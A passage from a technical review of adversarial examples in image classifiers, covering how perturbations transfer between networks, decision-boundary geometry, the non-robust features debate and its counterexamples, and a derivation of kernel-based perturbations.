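The count of 25 dimensions mostly reflects how far the perturbation budget exceeds the image's distance from the decision boundary, not the number of separate weaknesses. For example, a linear classifier with two labels is sensitive to only one direction, its weight vector. Yet if an image lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary and the budget is 5, the formula still gives 25 orthogonal adversarial directions, each with a small component along that vector.

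*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025) builds the perturbation for a single image from the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how strongly each class score responds to each pixel. With ten classes, the matrix has ten rows, so in a linear approximation at most ten independent directions affect the scores.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) concluded that Tramèr and colleagues' subspaces were ill-defined. Tramèr and colleagues had clipped any pixel outside the range from black to white before giving the image to the model, which changes a vector's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped vectors was still exactly orthogonal. The space may still have about 25 dimensions, because vectors can be independent without being orthogonal, but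 the formula no longer guarantees it. The evidence of sharing is less affected, because the perturbations counted as transferring did fool both networks.

### How far apart two boundaries lie

Tramèr and colleagues also directly measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They started at a test image, moved in a fixed direction in steps of 0.05, and recorded how far they had gone when each model's answer changed. The difference between two models' distances is the inter-boundary distance in that direction. They used three kinds of direction: towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random input that the source model put in another class.

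Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network were compared in pairs. For most pairs, the gap between the two models' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input image to either boundary. For example, in the direction of the nearest image of another class, the logistic regression's boundary was at a distance of about 4, and the gaps between it and the other models' boundaries were below 1. Some of this agreement follows from accuracy, since any accurate model's prediction must change somewhere between an image of a 3 and an image of a 7.

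Two networks' decision boundaries need not lie close together in adversarial directions, so the results there are more informative. On average, a test image was 1.64 from an undefended network's boundary in that network's adversarial direction, and the gap to a second network's boundary was 0.32. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum would therefore typically cross both, which fits the 2013 result that lengthening perturbations greatly increased transfer. If both networks were linear and equally far from their boundaries, these averages would imply a cosine of 1.64/(1.64 + 0.32), or 0.84, between their weight vectors. The angle between their adversarial directions would then be about 33 degrees, making them similar but not identical.

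The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in adversarial directions when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that its "one-vs-rest" design, in which a separate classifier picks out each digit, caused this by changing the problem that the attack solves. If they were right, a detail of the training method was enough to change which directions an attacker finds.

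### One perturbation for many images

The directions so far belong to individual images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found universal perturbations, single vectors that change a classifier's answer on most natural images. In the formal definition, which *BackWeak* (2025) restates, a vector v of limited length is universal if

Pr[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where k(x) is the predicted label, x is an image drawn at random from the data, and δ is the share of images on which v may fail. With δ = 0.2, the vector must change the answer on at least 80% of images. The definition counts changed answers, including those that were wrong to begin with.

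Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the decision boundary has a related shape around different images. Otherwise, a vector that moved one image across the boundary would have no particular effect on another.

Universal perturbations also tend to transfer better between models and datasets than perturbations computed for single images, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025). This is plausible, because a vector that must work on thousands of images can't depend on the details of the source model's gradient at any one image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues computed a single perturbation that fools many versions of CLIP, a type of model that matches images to captions, across different images and tasks.

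Transfer between models trained on different datasets is evidence that the vulnerability doesn't come from the quirks of one training set. But the early layers of convolutional networks detect edges and textures, which nearly all photographs contain, so a weakness shared at that level could come from what photographs have in common or from how convolutional networks process them.

Attackers can compute universal perturbations without any training images. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), such perturbations transferred between convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The source network's weights were still learned from images, so this result doesn't show that the flaw lies in the models rather than the data.

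### Learning a space of directions for a whole dataset

A universal perturbation usually succeeds less often than one tailored to each image, but tailored perturbations often fail on other models. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* (Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by writing each image's perturbation as a weighted sum of universal directions. The resulting attacks transferred well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

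Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, developed this idea into a study of where the directions come from. They reasoned that decision boundaries and data distributions are properties of a whole dataset, so adversarial directions should be studied at that level too. In their model, a perturbation has the form

r(x) = Π( a₁(x)d₁ + a₂(x)d₂ + … + a_M(x)d_M )

The directions d₁ to d_M are the same for every image, and only the coefficients a₁ to a_M change. Π is a non-linear projection, of a kind also used in PGD. With one direction and a fixed coefficient, the formula describes a universal perturbation. If M equaled the number of pixel values and the directions were independent, the sum could produce any perturbation, so the model is informative only if M is much smaller.

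Liu and Canu trained the directions with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step without revising earlier ones. This avoids searching every combination of directions, but it doesn't guarantee the best set.

Researchers found support in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for the existence of an adversarial space embedded in the larger space of all images. The adversarial space they learned on one network also worked on others. The space of a network with standard training was a subset of the space of a robust network. From these two findings, they inferred that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

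Finding that two models are vulnerable within the same subspace is weaker evidence that they share adversarial directions than finding that the same perturbation fools both. Two models could be vulnerable in perpendicular directions within the same plane. An attacker who adjusted the coefficients on the plane's basis vectors for each model would then fool both, but a perturbation made for one model would not fool the other.

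A learned subspace is impressive only to the extent that it outperforms a random subspace of the same size. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random 500-dimensional subspace contains, on average, about 16% of the squared length of any given vector, or about 40% of its length. For a linear classifier, an attacker restricted to that subspace would need a perturbation only about 2.5 times as long as an unrestricted attacker would.

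### The data or a bias that the models share

If the learned space passes both checks, its success on new architectures would rule out the peculiarities of one network as the main cause. It would not show that the data is the cause, because networks trained on the same images usually have other things in common. They learn by gradient descent and consist of layers, and most image networks use convolutions. If these shared traits led them all to rely on the same few of the many available patterns, the learned space would transfer just as well.

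The CIFAR-10 training set labels only 50,000 points in the space of possible images. Many different boundaries could pass between those points and separate the classes accurately, and the learning method determines which one a model learns.

The subset finding also supports the data explanation only in part. If the data alone fixed the adversarial directions, two networks trained on the same images should have the same space of such directions, whatever the training method, but Liu and Canu found a larger space for the robust network. The directions that both networks share could come from the data, but the additional ones must depend on how the robust network was trained or on some other difference between the two.

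Some evidence gives stronger support to the view that the vulnerability comes from the data. Jetley and Lord (2018) found that image networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify. If so, any model that can detect a direction that predicts the label well should learn to use it, and different models would share a vulnerability because they had learned the same useful pattern. This explanation still depends on different models learning the same patterns.

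Other evidence favours shared bias. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a helper network learned to perturb inputs to fool one residual network. The perturbed inputs transferred much better to other residual networks than to other architectures. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found similar perturbations among related architectures. If the data were the only cause, transfer should not depend on how similar the architectures are.

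The same disagreement exists about what networks learn in general. *Position* (2026), a paper on generating network weights, describes a hypothesis that successful models of any architecture converge on a common structure because they learn from the same underlying world. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the weights of trained networks occupy a shared low-dimensional subspace, and suggests that architecture may shape this subspace more than other factors do. It leaves comparisons between architectures open. Convergence of either internal representations or weights would make shared failures unsurprising, but neither shows directly which pixels an attacker should change.

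### The boundary in fifty directions

In November 2026 Paiton and colleagues published more careful measurements of the decision boundary. They tested standard and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16 on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest one orthogonal to all those already found, up to 50 directions. The search kept every pixel within its valid range, so the results needed no clipping afterwards.

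This test is much stricter than the umbrella arrangement. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the search on a linear classifier with two labels would find one direction and then fail, because a step orthogonal to the weight vector leaves the score unchanged. With ten labels, it would fail after at most nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 image and stopped only because they had set that limit. The boundary must therefore bend around the image in ways that a linear approximation misses.

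The table shows accuracy on test images moved a given l2 distance along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions. Without perturbation, the network with standard training was 95.25% accurate and the adversarially trained one 90.83%.

| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 79.06% | 83.82% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
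| Standard | 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.47% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36.33% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.57% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.72% | 5.45% | 13.62% | 17.26% |

A change of length 0.25 is equivalent to changing each of an image's 3,072 numbers by little more than one brightness level out of 255. Even in the tenth direction, a change of this size made the standard network misclassify most images.

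The boundary also stayed close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated points. The average distances exclude mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range, which may make the boundary look somewhat closer than it is. For the standard network, at least 40% of mixtures remained after this exclusion.

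On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of test images, and in a six-dimensional subspace of the standard network the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, which means many perturbations soon reach the limit of that range. This is another reason to be cautious about the average of 44 directions from 2017, although that figure came from different networks and a different search method.

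Training method affected the geometry much more than architecture did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter. The two standard networks had nearly the same boundary distances. Of the adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had the more distant boundary, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training had only a modest effect. Adversarially training the target increased the gap between the two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, too little to stop perturbations of length 5. They used an older form of adversarial training and measured along the undefended network's directions, so the two results don't conflict.

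The evidence on architecture is narrower than the evidence on training. ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 are both residual networks, and Paiton and colleagues trained or obtained only one copy of each version for CIFAR-10. For the WideResNet, they measured curvature on just ten images in eight-dimensional subspaces, because the calculation takes a lot of computing power. A kernel machine or a LeNet might have a quite different boundary.

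### Similar geometry in different directions

Two networks with the same boundary distances and curvatures may be vulnerable in different directions. The simplest example is the two linear learners that rely on different pixels. Their boundaries are both flat and can be equally far from an image, but an attack on one has no effect on the other.

Paiton and colleagues compared summary statistics for each network, not the directions themselves, so their comparison can't establish whether networks share the same 50 adversarial directions. To test this, a researcher could take the 50 directions found for an image on one network and calculate what share of each direction's squared length lies, on average, in the subspace spanned by the 50 directions found for the same image on the other network. The average would be about 1.6% for unrelated subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and 100% for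 identical ones. Repeating the calculation with two networks of the same architecture, trained from different random weights, would show how much of any shortfall from 100% was due to architecture rather than chance.

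## Training on relabelled adversarial images, and the counterexamples

Shared adversarial directions alone don't show whether a weakness comes from the data, so some researchers changed the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person and only a faint adversarial perturbation linked each image to its label. Networks trained on this set still classified many unmodified images correctly.

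### What counts as a non-robust feature

The definitions assume two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution. A useful feature therefore tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it keeps a correlation of at least γ with the label after an attacker has changed each image in the most damaging way the budget allows:

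E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative, so it points to the wrong class.

For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x + b, the calculation is short. A perturbation of l2 length ε can lower y·f(x) by at most ε‖w‖. Because f has variance 1, ‖w‖ equals 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of w. If the feature's correlation with the label is ρ before the attack, then afterwards it is

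ρ − ε/σ

With ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the feature is non-robust whenever σ is below 2.5. So non-robust linear features are directions in which images differ only slightly, but the difference correlates with the label. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes of points with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. For a fixed total variance, the attacker gains least when the points vary equally in every direction.

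Standard training lowers the loss by using any feature that correlates with the label, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

### The relabelling experiment

The CIFAR-10 version had four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the original images in the standard way. This is the source network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and run 100 steps of PGD to make the source network assign the image to that class. The perturbation may have an l2 length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per pixel value.
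3. Label the perturbed image as the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

The target classes came from one of two rules. In the random version, each image's target was equally likely to be any of the ten classes. In the fixed version, it was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so birds were labelled "cat" and cats were labelled "deer". A network that learned only from the visible objects in the fixed version would label birds as cats and get every test image wrong.

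As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained source network. The last column of the table gives accuracy on test images relabelled by the fixed rule, so classifying a bird as a cat counts as correct.

| Source network | Target classes | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 63.3% | – |
| Standard | Fixed | 43.7% | 16.2% |
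| Adversarially trained | Random | 25.2% | – |
| Adversarially trained | Fixed | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. The 43.7% is the most striking result, because a network that learned the visible content of the training images would consistently give the wrong answer. The control shows that not just any small perturbation with a new label has this effect. Perturbations of this size rarely change the answers of an adversarially trained network, and the network trained on the images perturbed this way mostly learned the visible animals.

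The result also holds on other test sets. The same networks scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images. On a nine-class subset of ImageNet, the random version gave 87.9% and the fixed version 64.4%.

Other groups have reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10, though often more weakly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reports 46.8% accuracy with random targets and 21.9% with fixed ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.0% and 33.4%. All four results are well above chance, but the size of the effect evidently depends on details of the attack and training.

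### Leaked robust features

The random version might also work because the attack leaves traces of robust features in the images. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. If a coin toss decides each new label, the feature is at first uncorrelated with the labels. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards each image's new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network could learn this correlation and then do well on real cats and dogs, where the feature appears at full strength.

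Fixed targets prevent this. If every cat is relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature's correlation with the new labels starts at −1, and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would misclassify real images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten robust linear features. The classifier got 23.5% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images right after training on the random version, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed version. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but in the original paper 88% is the result for the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so the leak accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. This is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features could leak more. The 25.2% accuracy in the control with random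 targets may come from a leak of about the same size.

The fixed version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower. Goh found no sign of a leak in it and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of its accuracy.

### Do architectures that learn more also receive more attacks?

If non-robust features explain transfer, an architecture that learns them easily should also be easy to fool with attacks that use them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a DenseNet. They trained each on the fixed-target images, which they had made using a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on unmodified test images. They also trained a standard model of each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it.

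The accuracies were between 25% and 50%, and the transfer rates between 60% and 100%. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images also had higher transfer rates. Any misclassification counted as transfer, and the paper does not specify whether the denominator includes images that failed to fool the source network. The pattern held when Ilyas and colleagues counted only cases where the target network chose the attacker's class.

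This is what the data explanation predicts, but five architectures is a small sample, and one of them was the source's own. A network built like the source might both learn more from the source's perturbations and be fooled by them more easily, in which case architectural similarity would explain both results. All five networks trained on the same original images, so the differences in their transfer rates can't come from the data. The non-robust features may be in the data, but architecture seems to affect how many of them a network learns.

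### Copying the source network

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the new network was indirectly copying the source network (distillation). He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes, then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set.

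A network can pass on what it has learned even through images from another task. Wallace used a network trained on MNIST to label pictures of clothing with digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT group replied that their own explanation predicts this kind of copying. Because the experiment works across architectures, the new network cannot be copying weights and must be learning the source network's features. If those features didn't predict labels on real images, the new network wouldn't predict them either.

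Another reason the reply is convincing for the fixed version is that the new label depends only on the original class, so any information about the source network must be in the perturbation. In Wallace's experiments, the labels themselves carried such information because they were the source network's predictions. If the network labels a certain cat as a dog, for example, that mistake shows something about how it represents both.

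Wallace's result weakens the inference from this experiment to other kinds of learner. The new network learns what the source network had already extracted from the data, so the experiment can't show which patterns a different kind of learner would have found. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) offers some evidence that the source matters. It measured how well networks learned from relabelled adversarial images, and their accuracy varied with how long the source network had trained. The data was the same each time, so the perturbations must also have depended on the state of the source network.

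### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to make adversarial examples that fool one network without using features that other networks share. The attack pushes an image towards a target class on network f while holding ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, to the correct label. All eleven are ResNet-18s with different random starting weights. Each step is

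xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · ( ∇ₓ L(f, xᵗ, y_target) + average over i of ∇ₓ L(fᵢ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The first gradient lowers the loss of f for the wrong class. The second lowers the loss of the other ten networks for the true class y, which discourages any change that would fool them too.

Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack. An example counted as transferring if this network assigned it to the attack's target class.

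| Attack | Budget | Fools f | Transfers to a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | l-infinity, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | l2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | l2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The attack still fooled f almost every time, but its examples rarely transferred to other networks. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. After training on his examples, new networks classified 2.5% (l-infinity) and 2.8% (l2) of unmodified test images correctly. They had instead learned from the visible content, and their predictions matched the shifted labels on 75.9% and 70.8% of test images.

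These results show that a network can have weaknesses that other networks trained on the same data do not share. They are weaker evidence that the perturbations contain no useful features. The second gradient adds evidence for the true class, so it might cancel target-class features in the other networks instead of removing them.

Engstrom and colleagues cited a network that followed the perturbation more often than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%, as evidence that networks prefer the non-robust features. That preference evidently depends on the set-up, because Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results were mixed. With the l2 budget, the new network followed the perturbation slightly more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. With the l-infinity budget, it followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

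### Vulnerability in data without fragile patterns

Nakkiran designed a simple task, telling all-black images from all-white ones, to show that a network can be vulnerable even when the data has no non-robust features in any intuitive sense. Black pixels are −1 and white pixels +1, plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier that checks whether the average pixel value is above zero gives the same answer after any change of up to 0.9 per pixel.

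Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images. After one pass through the data, the network was still robust. Once it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of only 0.01 per pixel flipped its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to separate nearly identical images, which required its output to change steeply over short distances.

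Here the vulnerability comes from overfitting, though the data also contributes because it contains the label errors. Overfitting need not be the only other source. A rival account attributes the vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions interfere.

Nakkiran also objected to the formal definition of useful, non-robust features, which he considers empty. For any robust feature, there is another function that gives the same values on real images but changes sharply very close to them. The definition counts this second function as a useful, non-robust feature, so every dataset has some. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a simpler construction that adds a fragile, useless feature to a robust, useful one, producing a feature that is useful but fragile.

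Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such cases, but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out. An attack on Goh's combined feature would change only the useless part, so the robust part would be paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on the result would fail on real images. Networks trained on the fixed-target images did not fail, so the perturbations must have contained something that predicts labels by itself. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Later work on kernels avoids the problem with the definition by using the kernel's eigenvectors as the features.

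Engstrom and colleagues also accepted the two counterexamples. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the dataset alone is responsible, and they suggested that only certain architectures might be able to learn some features. They also pointed out that new networks learned nothing from Nakkiran's non-transferable examples, which fell on the same trend line as the five architectures. This supports a link between transfer and useful features, but the new point is not independent evidence, as the architectures were, because Nakkiran designed the attack to prevent transfer.

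### Other ways of learning from the same images

All the networks so far learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used three methods that learn without labels to test whether non-robust features are useful there too. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it learns to remove added noise.

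Their training data came from another of the 2019 procedures, which adjusts the pixels of a randomly chosen image until a standard network's last-layer activations resemble those for a second image. The altered image still looks like the first but is given the second image's label. Supervised networks learn well from such data. In the 2019 experiments, one reached 87.68% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images.

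Li and colleagues trained each network on the altered images, then trained a linear classifier on its representations using the assigned labels. They divided the classifier's test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. The ratio was 0.433 for contrastive learning, and the lowest among the four methods, which included supervised learning, was 0.307. When they instead built the data with an adversarially trained network, so that the data contained robust features, the lowest ratio was 0.791.

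In these experiments, transfer depended more on the training method than on the architecture. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that only one kind of training uses. They compared these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. The comparison is inexact because nobody planted the non-robust features, and these features predict labels on unmodified images, which a planted pattern would not do.

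The test may also underrate non-robust features. In the altered images, only the assigned label indicates that the faint pattern matters. Training without labels does little to preserve the pattern, and contrastive learning even trains the network to ignore many small changes. A method can therefore get a low ratio because it discards the pattern, even if the pattern is present in the data.

Even so, the data seems to explain only part of the transfer. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that transfer between two supervised networks depends on their shared training objective as well as their shared dataset.

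### Telling the two kinds apart

In January 2026 Crawford and colleagues proposed a way to tell, for a single adversarial example, whether it relies on features of the data. They call those that do not "adversarial bugs". Their method uses four copies of the attacked network with the same architecture and training but different random starting weights. They average the four copies' output probabilities and compare the average for the original image x with that for the adversarial image x′:

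score = JS( average output for x, average output for x′ ) / (typical JS for two real images of these classes)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' outputs as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly changed, so the weakness is specific to the attacked network.

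To check the score, they first repeated Nakkiran's experiment. Training on non-transferable examples gave test accuracies of 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary PGD examples. They then flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Non-transferable examples kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network gave the correct label again. So the perturbations that didn't transfer to other networks also usually stopped working on the network they were made for once the images were altered in these ways.

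The next table covers standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. For each, it gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 under a 100-step PGD attack and the share of successful adversarial examples that score below 0.05.

| Budget per pixel | Standard: accuracy | Standard: score below 0.05 | SAM: accuracy | SAM: score below 0.05 |
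|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

On the standard network, about half of the successful examples at 1/255 were bugs by this measure, but hardly any were at 8/255. At the smallest budget, an attack succeeds mainly on images already close to the boundary, where small differences between trained copies matter most. With a larger budget, PGD can reach changes that affect all the copies. Bugs still exist at 8/255, as Nakkiran's 98.6% success rate shows, but PGD rarely finds them unless the attacker specifically looks for them.

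Training with SAM removed most of the bugs but left the non-robust features as fragile as before. The average l2 length needed to change the features was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training. SAM's different effects on the two kinds of example are good evidence that they reflect different weaknesses. Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were similar.

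An example with a score above 0.05 may not transfer in the sense of fooling another network, because the copies' probabilities can change noticeably without their answers changing. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to lie on a continuum.

A more basic limitation for studying transfer between architectures is that the four copies share the attacked network's architecture and training method as well as its data. If all ResNet-50s had a weakness that came from their layers, the method would count it as a feature of the data. An ensemble that included a LeNet and a kernel machine would better test what comes from the data alone.

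### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, removing them from the training data should make networks more robust without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by applying the activation-matching procedure with an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images. The new images should contain only features that the robust network uses. The table gives accuracy on the original test images under l2 attacks.

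| Training | No attack | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, rebuilt images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%. Because the kind of network and the training method stayed the same, this is perhaps the clearest evidence that vulnerability depends on the data. But the network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and later tests found a larger gap. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on rebuilt images was 42.2% accurate against perturbations of up to 3/255 per pixel. At 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

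Most of the successful examples at 8/255 seemed to use non-robust features, although the procedure was meant to remove these from the data. Only 6.4% had a score below 0.05, so adversarial bugs seem to explain little of the gap.

Springer and colleagues had offered a possible explanation in 2021. They took networks trained on relabelled adversarial images and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. On the nine-class ImageNet subset, networks trained with fixed targets scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, slightly above chance. They concluded that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a dataset of robust patterns would still contain those parts, and a network could learn non-robust features from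 them again.

Crawford and colleagues argue that a feature depends on both the data and how a network processes it, so the same picture of a dog can support a robust feature in one network and a fragile one in another.

### Why the result covers only some adversarial examples

The fixed-target experiment shows that perturbations from a standard attack on a standard network contain patterns that predict the labels of real images. A new network trained on these adversarial examples reached 43.7% accuracy, which it could not have done if all adversarial examples were flaws of individual networks.

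That accuracy describes the training set as a whole, so it doesn't show that every example was informative. A network can learn a lot from a minority of informative images, as Wallace's did from 18,768 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Even if many of the perturbations had contained nothing useful, the rest might have been enough to produce a similar result. Nakkiran's attack shows that nearly every image has adversarial examples without a transferable pattern, at perturbation budgets where PGD usually finds examples with one.

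The non-transferable examples are less of a problem for an explanation of shared vulnerability than for a theory of all adversarial examples, since an example that fools only one network needs no shared cause. The harder problem is that the perturbations always came from a trained network, which had already influenced the patterns they contained.

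## Perturbations computed from kernels, without a trained network

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) computed perturbations using only the training images, their labels and a formula describing an architecture. These perturbations fooled trained networks. The formula, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how similar two images are for a very wide network during training.

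### From weight gradients to a kernel

When a network takes a training step on one image, its output on other images changes too. Suppose the network has weights θ and gives a training image xᵢ the score f(xᵢ), and the image's label yᵢ is +1 or −1. With the squared loss ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², a gradient step of size η changes the weights by

η (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇_θ f(xᵢ)

To a linear approximation, this changes the score of another image x by

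η (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) × [ ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(xᵢ) ]

The inner product in square brackets is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, xᵢ). The gradients in it are taken with respect to the weights, not the pixels as in an attack. K is large when training on one image greatly changes the score of the other.

In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights. In a wider network, each weight has to move less to fit the labels. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable random starting weights and very small steps, K stays fixed throughout training. Its value is then the average inner product over random starting weights, as *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) defines it, and no longer depends on any one network's weights. (The attacks in that survey use the same kernel for a different purpose, to alter training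 images so that models trained on them fail on normal images.)

For the two-layer networks in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiments, the kernel has a simple form:

K(x, xᵢ) = (1/2 − φ/2π) × (x · xᵢ)

where φ is the angle between the two images, treated as vectors. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs zero unless its weighted sum of the pixels is positive. The bracket is the probability that a unit with random weights is active for both images, since only such units carry the effect of training from one to the other. A network with other layers would have a different formula, so the kernel still encodes an architecture even though it contains no trained weights.

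With a fixed kernel, the result of training can be written down in advance. Let K without arguments stand for the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images, k(x) for the row of values between x and each training image, and Y for the list of labels. After training for time t, the average score over random starts is

f_t(x) = k(x) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

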